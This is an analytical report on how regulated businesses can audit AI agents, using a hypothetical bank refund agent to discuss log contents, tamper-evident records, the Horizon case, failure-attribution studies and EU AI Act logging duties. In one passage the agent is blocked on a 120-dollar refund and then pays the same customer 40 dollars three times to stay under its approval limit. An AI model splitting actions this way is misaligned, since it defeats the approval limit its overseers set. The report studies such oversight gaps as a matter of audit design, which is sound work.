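# Inspectability, accountability and operating limits for AI in regulated industries

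## What regulated industries require of automated decisions

Businesses in regulated industries, such as banks, hospitals, drug makers and airlines, need an authority's permission to open and must then keep proving to that authority that they follow its rules. They have relied on automated decisions for decades. Statistical models score loan applicants, autopilots hold altitude, and software blocks suspicious card payments. More recently these businesses have begun to use systems built on language models, and some of these systems answer customers, change accounts or send money by themselves. Authorities require much the same of such a system as of a clerk or an autopilot. The business has to show what the system did (inspectability), say who is responsible for it (accountability) and show that the system stayed within its approved bounds (operating limits).

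### Permission, continuing duties and proof

A bank needs a charter, a drug maker needs a manufacturing authorisation, and an airline needs an operating certificate. The authority that grants the permission can also restrict or revoke it, so a company has more reason to answer the authority's questions than an ordinary complaint. Many other businesses also hold licences, so whether an industry counts as regulated is a matter of degree. A café, for example, has to pass a hygiene inspection, but inspectors don't review how it decides which customers get discounts.

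Permission to operate comes with duties that last as long as the business does and govern much of how it works internally. A bank must hold capital against losses, screen its customers, describe its fees truthfully and handle complaints. An airline must maintain each aircraft on a schedule and keep the maintenance records.

The sharpest difference between regulated industries and the rest of the economy is that regulated companies must be able to show they followed the rules. US drug law treats a medicine as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the medicine itself has no defect. An agency that wants to fine a bank still has to establish a breach, but in day-to-day supervision the bank has to produce the evidence an examiner requests. A system that treated every customer correctly but kept no record of how it did so would still be a problem at the next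 examination.

A firm's legal duties stay the same when software takes over work from staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told its examiners in November 2026 that AI does not change banks' underlying legal obligations, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. A bank also generally remains accountable when it buys the system from another company. This matters because a system usually involves both a provider, which builds or supplies it, and a deployer, which uses it in its own business, and the provider may not hold a banking licence.

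### Predictive models, language models and agents

A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a category, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The same applicant ordinarily gets the same score until someone retrains the model. A language model takes text and produces text. It usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get a differently worded answer and occasionally a different decision. An AI agent uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools, such as issuing a payment. A wrong credit score does no harm until someone relies on it, but an agent can do harm directly, for example by sending a mistaken payment.

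The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, proposed in June 2026 that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB dropped the idea from its final text in October and warned firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The final text adds that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Firms can assume that an employee who moves to a new department will keep roughly the same judgement, but they need to test that assumption for an agent each time its tools or prompts change.

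In this hypothetical example, a bank uses an AI agent for its customer-service chat. A customer writes that she paid a 35-dollar overdraft fee only because her salary arrived a day late. The agent reads her message, looks up the fees on her account, retrieves the bank's refund policy, and pays, refuses or passes the case on. It may refund up to 50 dollars on its own. For refunds above 50 dollars and up to 500 dollars, it prepares the payment and waits for a named employee to approve it. It may not pay refunds above 500 dollars. The bank is the deployer, and an outside company provides the language model.

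The sums are small, but the agent moves money with nobody watching, and supervisors now care more about that than about how advanced the technology is. According to the OCC, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The 50-dollar threshold is also a small example of the clear, risk-based triggers the FSB now recommends for when an agent must seek human approval.

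### Three requirements and their ancestors

Inspectability means that an authorised outsider can find out what a system did, what information it used and which version was running. The best-known precedent is the flight recorder, which the Australian chemist David Warren proposed after a series of unexplained crashes of the Comet jet airliner in the 1950s. A recorder stores measurements that engineers chose in advance, and investigators interpret them. Drug makers' controlled electronic records are a closer precedent. Since 1997, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation known as Part 11 has required time-stamped audit trails, in which later changes may not obscure earlier entries.

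Accountability means that someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Regulated industries have long assigned it to named people. Under EU medicines law, a "qualified person" certifies each batch before the manufacturer may sell it, and since 2016 each senior manager at a British bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. This works for medicines because the qualified person can refuse to certify a batch. It is much less clear whether anyone has that power over an AI agent that settles thousands of chats a day.

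Operating limits are the stated tasks, inputs, conditions, permissions and amounts within which a system may act. The classic example is an aircraft's flight manual, which sets maximum speeds, weights and altitudes that US rules forbid pilots to exceed. The manufacturer has shown that the aircraft is safe within those limits and makes no such claim beyond them. The refund agent's limits, two amounts in dollars, are less clear-cut than a limit on airspeed, which a pilot can read from an instrument. The rule "up to 50 dollars" does not specify whether three 35-dollar refunds to one customer on one afternoon count as three permitted payments or a single forbidden one.

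### The argument for designing them in

To meet these demands, a business has to have a way of capturing evidence in place before its system starts work, rather than waiting to investigate until an authority asks. A rule protects people only if someone can check compliance with it. Checking requires evidence, which usually cannot be produced later if nobody captured it while the system ran.

In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) write that a requirement "that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection". They sorted the technical criteria from two checklists that governments use when they buy AI, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* and Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, into topics such as training data, monitoring and explanation. For each topic, they asked what experts can already verify, what needs new technical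 work and what needs other disciplines. They assumed throughout that enough qualified reviewers exist, which is optimistic about the authorities' capacity.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, and Shen and colleagues assert it more than they defend it. A rule that nobody can check still guides people who want to follow it, and a court can order compensation for a harm without inspecting the process that caused it. The claim is more plausible in regulated industries, where the business bears the burden of proof. If nobody can check a rule, a careless bank faces no consequences for breaking it, and even a careful bank can't show that it was careful.

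How much evidence a check needs depends on the rule. Shen and colleagues note that monitoring a metric is relatively easy once someone has specified it, and that testing whether outputs stay below a threshold is among the simplest checks. To verify that the refund agent never paid more than 50 dollars without approval, an examiner needs the payment ledger and the list of approvals, both of which a bank would keep anyway. A rule against refusing refunds unfairly is harder to check, because the ledger records payments and may contain no trace of a refusal.

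The claim that evidence cannot be made later is the step most open to attack, and the history of the flight recorder includes a counterexample. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954 with no recorder on board. Months later, investigators at Farnborough in England produced the decisive evidence. They put the fuselage of another Comet into a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure repeatedly until the metal tore, after the equivalent of roughly 3,000 flights. Together with wreckage from the seabed, this test established metal fatigue as the cause.

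The Comet investigators relied on surviving wreckage and a second aircraft of the same type. For the refund agent, the wreckage corresponds to payment records in the ledger and any copy of the chat the customer kept. The second aircraft corresponds to a preserved copy of the exact version that made the decision, which may be unavailable because a provider may update or withdraw a model on its own schedule. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) counts vendor systems that change without the bank's adequate knowledge among the risks the OCC describes. Even with the right version, running the request a hundred more times would show how often the agent refuses requests like this customer's, but not which policy document it had retrieved when it refused her.

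Examiners can reconstruct an automated decision later if independent evidence survives and they can still test the system. But they can't recover information that existed only at the moment of decision, and with a language model that can be most of what they would want to know.

A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance every question an examiner will ask. Shen and colleagues ask what a deployer should log so that auditors can test fairness for a group that no one had thought to track. The later journal version, *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, raises the same question about a self-driving car with a very large number of learned components processing data at high speed, and does not answer it. Suppose customers who write in a second language complain, two years on, that the refund agent turns them down more often. An auditor can test the complaint by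 sorting customers' messages by language, but only if the bank kept the messages as well as the amounts and outcomes. Raw inputs therefore let auditors answer unforeseen questions that summary figures cannot. Keeping them also means holding more personal data, and the journal article lists what to retain and what access to give trusted auditors among the tensions that technical work alone will not resolve.

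The argument therefore supports a narrower requirement than making every AI model inspectable by construction. The tooling needed to examine decisions has to be in place before the first decision that someone may later want to examine. If a bank adds logging to its agent on a Tuesday, it can account for refunds made from then on, but not for earlier ones. Deployers can build much of this tooling into the software around the model, which they control, without waiting for the model's provider.

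### The instruments and their legal force

Few of the regulators' documents on AI in these industries are binding yet. The table lists the main ones as they stood at the end of 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by the 2026 Omnibus | Amendment in force 27 July 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) and 2 August 2028 (systems in products) | Providers and deployers | Binding, with fines |
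| US interagency model-risk guidance | 17 April 2026 | Banks, chiefly those with assets above $30 billion | No enforceable standards |
| OCC supervisory framework, Bulletin 2026-54 | 4 November 2026 | OCC examiners | No new requirements |
| FSB sound practices | 15 October 2026 | Financial institutions worldwide | Non-binding |
| EU GMP Annex 22 (AI in drug manufacturing) | Draft, July 2025 | Drug manufacturers | None as a draft |
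| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices | Final since December 2024 | Device makers | Non-binding |
| FDA guidance on AI in support of drug decisions | Draft, January 2025 | Drug companies | Non-binding |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposal on AI trustworthiness | November 2025 | Aviation industry | None as a proposal |
| US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap for AI safety assurance | 2024 | The agency and industry | None; a plan |

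The EU AI Act is the only binding law in the table. Its heaviest duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, took effect and postponed them. The earlier of the new dates covers stand-alone systems in sensitive uses, including credit assessment (National Law Review). The later one covers AI inside products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. Mondaq (2026), writing about the political agreement that preceded the final text, reported that machinery had received a full exemption from direct application of the Act and medical devices had not, so device makers will probably have to comply with two sets of rules at once. For aircraft, the Act applies mostly through the EU's civil aviation regulation, which the Omnibus also amends.

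American bank supervisors are less strict. *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011 and states that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing.

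That definition divides refund systems oddly. A bank could handle refunds with fixed rules, such as paying any first request under 50 dollars, with a predictive model that estimates whether a fee was charged in error, or with the agent. The guidance doesn't cover the fixed rules, because no statistical theory underlies them, or the agent, because it is agentic. It could cover only the predictive model, which is arguably the best understood of the three.

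The OCC's November framework partly fills that gap for examiners. It uses the US government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence", and focuses on generative and agentic systems. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), it creates no enforceable standards, but examiners may refer to it when they evaluate a bank's AI. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Steptoe still advises them to be ready to demonstrate that their controls work, which is sensible because examiners may use the framework anyway. State bank supervisors published their own framework in September 2026.

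The FSB cannot issue binding rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes its 12 practices as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks. National supervisors may still adopt some of the practices.

Little of the law written for AI applies to the refund agent. Returning a fee is not a judgement of creditworthiness, so the agent would probably not fall under the AI Act's high-risk duties on that ground, even after December 2027, and the American documents create no new obligations. The bank is still bound by existing consumer-protection law, including the US prohibition on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. If the agent misstates a fee or withholds a refund that the customer's contract promises, the same law applies as if a clerk had done it, and the bank's examiner can ask the same questions about how it happened.

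## What a record needs before a decision can be inspected

Suppose a bank examiner wants to know whether a 120-dollar refund that the bank's AI agent paid last March followed the bank's own rules. The bank's log has one line on the refund, listing the tool the agent called, the amount and the time. The examiner can confirm that the money moved, but she can't tell who, if anyone, approved the payment. Millions more lines like this one wouldn't help her. Inspectability therefore depends on what each record contains and on whether an outsider has good reason to believe it.

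### Monitoring, observability and public transparency

People often use inspectability interchangeably with monitoring and observability. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs so that staff can react, for example through an alert when an AI agent pays more refunds in an hour than usual. A bank can monitor its agent closely and keep no record afterwards. Observability is a software engineering term for being able to work out what is happening inside a system from the data it emits. Engineers often keep only a sample of that data and delete it after a few weeks. This is usually enough to fix a recurring fault, but not to answer an examiner's question about one customer on one day in March.

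Transparency to the public means publishing information about a system, such as a notice that customers are chatting with software. Whether a bank can account for its refunds doesn't depend on how much it publishes. The evidence for a refund includes customers' messages and balances, which the bank may show its examiner but must keep from nearly everyone else.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of what the evidence must contain. It uses "auditability" to mean roughly what this report calls inspectability. The paper argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but by accountability it means only that an auditor can establish whether the system complied and who was responsible. The definition does not cover whether anyone then has to answer for what the system did.

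### The five conditions

Nian and colleagues start from the result of an audit and work backwards. A defensible audit ends in a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action being examined, c is the part of the run in which it happened, and ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy. r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on one condition, and the paper defines two metrics for each condition.

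**Recoverable actions.** The record must contain the policy-relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them. *Action coverage rate* is the share of these actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields recorded for the actions that appear. If the agent makes 200 refunds and the log has an entry for each, but every entry holds only three of the six fields an examiner needs, coverage is 1 and fidelity is 0.5.

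A record should cover the whole run, because an action can look different once an auditor knows what came before it. Suppose an agent tries to refund a customer 120 dollars, the bank's software blocks the payment for lack of approval, and the agent then pays the same customer 40 dollars three times. A log of successful payments would show three permitted refunds but not the blocked attempt. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of phases, such as retries, approvals and handovers, that an auditor can identify from the record. *Gap burden* is the total length of the missing phases, measured in steps or time. Both metrics are necessary because a record that covers nine phases out of ten may have missed one step or a thousand. Even with both, an auditor who finds no approval phase in the log can't tell whether nobody gave approval or the software failed to log it, a problem the paper leaves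 open.

**Checkable policy.** This condition covers only structural policies, which are rules a machine can check against recorded fields, such as "Refunds above 50 dollars need prior approval." The paper lists rules that can't be checked this way, such as "Do not refuse refunds unfairly," as an open research problem. The *structural policy decidability rate* is the share of policies for which the record permits a verdict. *Audit detection latency* is the time between a violation and the earliest moment someone could establish it from the record.

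**Attributable responsibility.** An auditor must be able to trace an action back from whatever carried it out to whoever started it. For a large refund, the chain might run from the payment system to the refund tool, the agent, the employee who approved the refund and the customer who asked for it. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which the auditor can recover the entire chain, and *attribution chain depth* is the average number of links recovered. Many logs would name only the refund tool's service account, which is one link.

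The record must have **evidence integrity**, which means protection against later changes. *Integrity strength* ranges from level 0 (no protection) to level 3 (digitally signed entries). *Verification cost* is the time needed to check the protection over the full record.

Three of these ten metrics (latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how slow or laborious the audit will be. A run counts as auditable when the other seven meet thresholds that the deployer has set. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds, which they list as a limitation. This is a large gap for a regulated business, because a bank can choose thresholds it already meets.

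### The missing approver

The log line for the 120-dollar refund records a tool, an amount and a time. To check the refund against the rule on prior approval, an examiner also needs to know who approved it and when. Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition about a record L and a policy π that requires a set of fields F. If at least one field in F is absent from every entry that could be relevant to the policy, then π(L) = ⊥, where ⊥ means "undecidable from this record".

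A policy is decidable only if the fields recovered from all the relevant entries together include every field in F. If a field in F appears in none of the entries, the examiner can neither confirm nor refute that the bank followed its rule, and adding more entries in the same format wouldn't change that.

The result follows almost directly from how the paper defines "decidable", and the authors say it isn't deep. The definition is also a little too strict. If every refund in a day's complete log was 50 dollars or less, the log shows compliance even without an approver field, because no refund needed approval. The missing field matters only for refunds where it could change the answer. An examiner would probably learn more from the number of individual refunds that nobody can check than from the paper's metric, the share of policies that are decidable.

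A column for the approver's name is not enough on its own. The log also needs the time of the approval, to show that it came before the payment, and a link to the exact payment, since an employee who approved 60 dollars has not approved 120. An empty cell could mean that nobody approved the payment or that the software failed to record the name.

Even a complete entry can mislead if the approval could not have stopped the action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a paper from the company Ond Holdings, proposes recording how enforceable each approval was. In the class "pre-execution gate", the payment waits for the decision. In the class "observe only", the evidence arrives after the action, so the reviewer could not have prevented it. Two further classes cover actions controlled by other software and actions that went ahead without a firm review gate. The same employee's name could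 appear in the log in all four cases, but the bank presumably meant its rule to require a "prior" approval that the payment had to wait for.

### Append-only, hash-chained and signed records

If the log is an ordinary database table, an administrator can fill in an empty approver field just before an examination and leave no trace. Engineers can make this harder in several ways.

*Append-only storage* lets users add new entries but not change or delete old ones. Its protection depends on the controls on whoever administers it, because that person may be able to turn the restriction off.

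A *hash chain* makes changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. The logging software works as follows:

1. It computes the fingerprint of entry 1 and copies it into entry 2.
2. It computes the fingerprint of entry 2, including the copied value, and copies that into entry 3.
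3. It continues in this way for every new entry.

If someone later changes the amount in entry 1, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite entry 2, which would break the link to entry 3, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer can quickly rewrite a hash chain, so the chain alone offers little protection against someone who controls the whole file, as a bank does with its own records. The usual remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as an auditor, at regular intervals. A rewritten chain then won't match the deposited value. The deposit also reveals the deletion of the most recent entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

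A *signed record* adds a digital signature, which the logging software produces with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't forge new entries. A bank that holds the key still can, so a signature gives an examiner more assurance when a separate party holds the key. As Nian and colleagues point out, a signature added today protects the record from today onwards but can't certify that nobody altered it before.

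*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), written at the company AlphaBitCore, has the longest list of assumptions behind such a scheme. It defines a signed, hash-linked entry with 18 fields, including the party on whose behalf the system acts, the permission it used, the software's decision to allow or deny the action, and a fingerprint of the inputs. None of the 18 is reserved for a human approver, so a bank would have to log the approval as a separate event. The paper proves that an attacker who gets a forbidden action past the scheme's checks must have forged a signature, broken the hash function or exploited a failure in the system's setup. Cryptography addresses the first two, but it doesn't guarantee that every payment reaches the log or that the component writing the log records events accurately.

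Rhodes and Kang propose a practical way to get a complete log. A company gives only one component the credentials to make changes, and a separate recorder has to seal the log entry before a change takes effect. In the refund example, only the payment component could move money, so the agent could not pay a refund without leaving an entry. The log may still miss refunds if branch staff can also issue them from another screen with its own credentials.

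These methods protect an entry only after it has been written. If a software fault records 53 dollars when the customer received 35, the wrong figure goes into the chain, gets a valid signature and passes every check.

### The Horizon case

British courts learned this only after great harm, in cases that involved no AI. Between 1999 and 2015 they convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting, because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon, kept an archive of branch transactions and protected the files with checksums, which are similar to the fingerprints described above. Fujitsu staff cited these controls in witness statements to vouch for the data.

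In December 2019 the High Court in London found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust". One fault, named after a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, caused Horizon to record a single £8,000 cash transfer there four times in 2015, making the branch appear £24,000 short. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the knowledge of the person running it, and that in the original system these transactions could look as if the branch had entered them.

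A checksum can show that an archived file still matches what the system first stored, but not that the stored record was accurate. Four copies of one transfer would pass the test, and so would a transaction that a Fujitsu engineer entered under the branch's identity. In the second case, an auditor tracing responsibility would identify the wrong person.

The law made such errors harder to expose. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended abolishing this requirement because it was increasingly hard to meet for complex systems and did not address the main causes of inaccurate records. After the repeal, the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. The presumption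 works reasonably well for a clock or scales, whose owner would soon notice a fault. Subpostmasters needed evidence of Horizon's faults to rebut it, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, in part because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing the legal presumption that computers operate correctly, which was still in force when the call closed that April. One difficulty is deciding which evidence a new rule should cover, since text messages and breath tests also depend on software.

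A bank that wanted to avoid a smaller version of the Horizon failure would compare the agent's log with records the agent doesn't write. The payment ledger and the customer's statement would both show 35 dollars. A refusal leaves no independent record, except perhaps the customer's copy of the chat.

### Whether five conditions are enough

Nian and colleagues claim that all five of their conditions are necessary and that a sixth would be redundant. They argue that each condition can fail while the others hold, and that any candidate for a sixth either belongs under an existing condition or constrains how to collect evidence. They place timeliness under checkable policy, where detection latency measures it, and interpretability mostly under recoverable actions. They treat privacy as a limit on what a company may record rather than a component of auditability.

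Accuracy is the best candidate for a further condition that the paper doesn't discuss. Record fidelity measures whether fields are present, and integrity strength measures how well the record is protected against later changes. The paper's formal model treats every log entry as a partial observation of a real event, so it assumes that entries are true. A system like Horizon could in principle score perfectly on all seven thresholds while recording transfers that never took place. Accuracy could be read as part of the first condition, if a "recoverable" action has to be one that really occurred. But the metrics for that condition don't test for this, so someone would have to add a check of entries against an independent source.

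Access to the record may be another requirement. A record of their transactions existed, but the people accused on the basis of Horizon data could not examine it properly. Access seems more like a legal arrangement than a property of the system, and it could reasonably be classed with privacy as a matter of audit design. The problem is smaller for a bank because its examiner can demand documents, though the bank's model provider may hold some of them.

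All five conditions are necessary for the full verdict, but not for every question an authority might ask. To establish that the agent once breached its absolute limit by refunding 700 dollars, an examiner needs the payment and the rule, but not the chain of responsibility. Weak integrity can also be tolerable if other records agree, as courts and auditors have long accepted with paper files. The paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof that the list is complete. The five conditions are derived from the five parts of the verdict, and a different verdict would lead to a different list.

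Privacy is also an important constraint in practice. A log detailed enough to satisfy the first four conditions contains customers' messages, account details and the instructions given to the agent, so it is worth stealing. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but acknowledge that they have not established which of these would leave a record good enough to audit.

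### How well existing agents are prepared

There is little direct evidence on how many deployed agents meet the five conditions. As a proxy, Nian and colleagues cite an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner classed 269 as critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. They reason that a project with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

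That inference is plausible, but the count is weak evidence about auditability itself, because a project could have unsafe tools and excellent logs. The number may also be inflated. A later version of the same scanner returned 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. The paper reports no comparable sorting of the 617, though 134 of them were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. All six projects are open source, and a bank's internal software may be better or worse.

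A separate experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, and an auditor who holds the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. With four to six agents, it assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the right agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy at naming the agent was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the other methods they tested. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the metric is ordinary accuracy, the surviving signal is weak. The method works only if someone installed the signal before the agents started writing, and it can't show whether an approval took place.

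The researchers built the scanner, recovery method and logging software that the paper uses to show that signed records are feasible. They acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case, and that they have not measured all five conditions on one deployed system and carried an audit through to a verdict.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The five conditions assume that a person or program can work out from a good record where a failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and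 they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

The researchers then gave the logs, a collection called Who&When, to language models. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the highest accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2%. Who&When became the standard test.

Part of the difficulty lay in the logs. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but generally not what it had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of its cases developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. The researchers built a new set of 220 failures that included inputs, tool results and system settings, then removed parts of the record to measure the effect. Their main method found the right step 30% of the time with the full record and 17% of the time without the inputs and settings. Removing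 only the inputs lowered accuracy more than removing only the settings. This is some of the most useful evidence available to a bank deciding what to keep, because it measures how much less useful a log is when it holds the agent's answers without the material behind them.

Better methods of analysis have also helped since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through the map. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of film rankings, another agent leaves out one film when comparing the rankings, and the final answer is wrong by one. The method traces the error to the comparison, as the human experts did.

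| Experiment | Failed runs | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 220 | 66% | 30% |
| Deng and colleagues, on Who&When | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, on Who&When Pro | 300 (89 for the agent) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

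Stronger models explain only part of the gain. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log at once and asked for the faulty step, the models found it in 15% to 18% of the Who&When cases. The same models found it in 32% to 38% of cases when they narrowed the log down by repeatedly halving it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports that larger models were not consistently better at the task when researchers prompted them directly.

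The last row of the table calls for some caution because the failures in Who&When Pro are artificial. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made all 12,326 of them by inserting one error into a successful run. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the insertion can leave traces that reveal where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the runs of one agent in the set and found that picking the last step with any written reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. A program could score well on those runs without analyzing the failure. Real failures are messier, so the 52.7% on Who&When is probably closer to what an auditor could expect from today's best methods.

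Researchers also disagree about whether each failure has a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 runs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. They often disagreed about what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write code first. The paper concludes that scores on earlier tests were low more because the tests assumed a single cause than because the models were weak.

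How much annotators disagree seems to depend on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators picked out the critical step in 400 runs from τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On 86 longer programming runs, kappa was 0.67. Customer-service agents in such tests work under written policies, which may make it easier to agree on where they went wrong. The refund agent resembles them, so its failures may also be easier to trace.

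Who or what is at fault depends on the rule for assigning fault as well as on the record. Suppose a search component retrieves last year's refund policy, the agent prepares a 300-dollar refund under it, and an employee approves the payment. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the retrieval is the decisive error because it came first. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later checker if the checker's job was to catch that kind of mistake, which would point to the employee. Both could work from the same complete log. No log can settle whether the employee is also morally or legally to blame.

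These experiments also start with runs already known to have failed, whereas in a bank somebody first has to notice that a refund was wrong. In most of the experiments, the program receives the correct answer to the task. When Chen and colleagues withheld that answer, accuracy on the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is the main binding AI-specific rule on logs. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor its operation.

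Article 12 covers little of the five conditions. It doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against tampering, and it specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. That last item is the only one Article 12 requires that resembles the approver field missing from the refund log.

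Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. Banks keep them with the documentation that financial-services law already requires. Six months is short for this purpose, because a customer who complains after two years would depend on the bank's other duties to keep records, or on its having chosen to keep the logs longer.

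Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. In 2025, European and international bodies were still drafting ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The log fields specified in these standards could therefore matter more to examiners than the wording of Article 12.

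The refund agent probably falls outside these requirements as long as it only returns fees. If the bank let it decide which customers may have an overdraft, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness, and Article 12 would apply once the postponed high-risk duties take effect.

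## Reconstructing what the system knew and which version acted

On 1 March the bank in the running example changes its fee table and starts refunding overdraft fees to customers who cover the overdraft within one business day. On 10 March a customer who did so asks for a refund of her 35-dollar fee. The agent looks up her account, searches the bank's documents and receives February's fee table, which allowed no such refund, so it turns her down. A log of its actions would list an account lookup, a document search and a reply, the same three entries that a correct refusal would have left.

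### Context and state

An examiner needs the agent's context to tell a wrong refusal from a correct one. Context is the information the agent had for that decision: the customer's messages, the bank's instructions, retrieved documents and tool call results. The examiner may also need the agent's state, which is what persists between decisions: the model version, settings, permissions and stored memory. A list of actions alone contains neither, and many different inputs could have led to the same actions.

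A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the software around it has to supply the whole context each time. A bank that saves each complete request as it is sent therefore has a record of everything the model received, which it never had with clerks. The request does not include what the model learned in training, which only the model version identifies.

For the refusal on 10 March, the bank would need to keep the following:

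| Item | Content in this case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version that replied | Did an update come before the refusal? |
| Settings | The values the software actually sent | Could a rerun use the same ones? |
| System instructions | The bank's standing instructions to the agent | Did the bank tell it to refuse? |
| User input | The customer's messages in full | What did she ask for? |
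| Retrieved documents | The text of the fee table, with its version | Which rules did the agent have? |
| Tool results | The dates and balances from the account lookup | Did she qualify? |
| Memory read and written | Notes from earlier chats, and any new note | Did an old mistake carry over? |
| Permissions in force | The 50- and 500-dollar limits and the available tools | Could it have paid? |

Some of these items are easy to record wrongly. Model names are often aliases that a provider can point at a new version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for log formats, therefore has separate fields for the model a company requested and the model that answered, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as examples. Logged settings can also be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) discloses that the experiment's logs listed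 a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had left out that setting, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Anyone who relied on those logs to repeat the experiment would have run it under different conditions.

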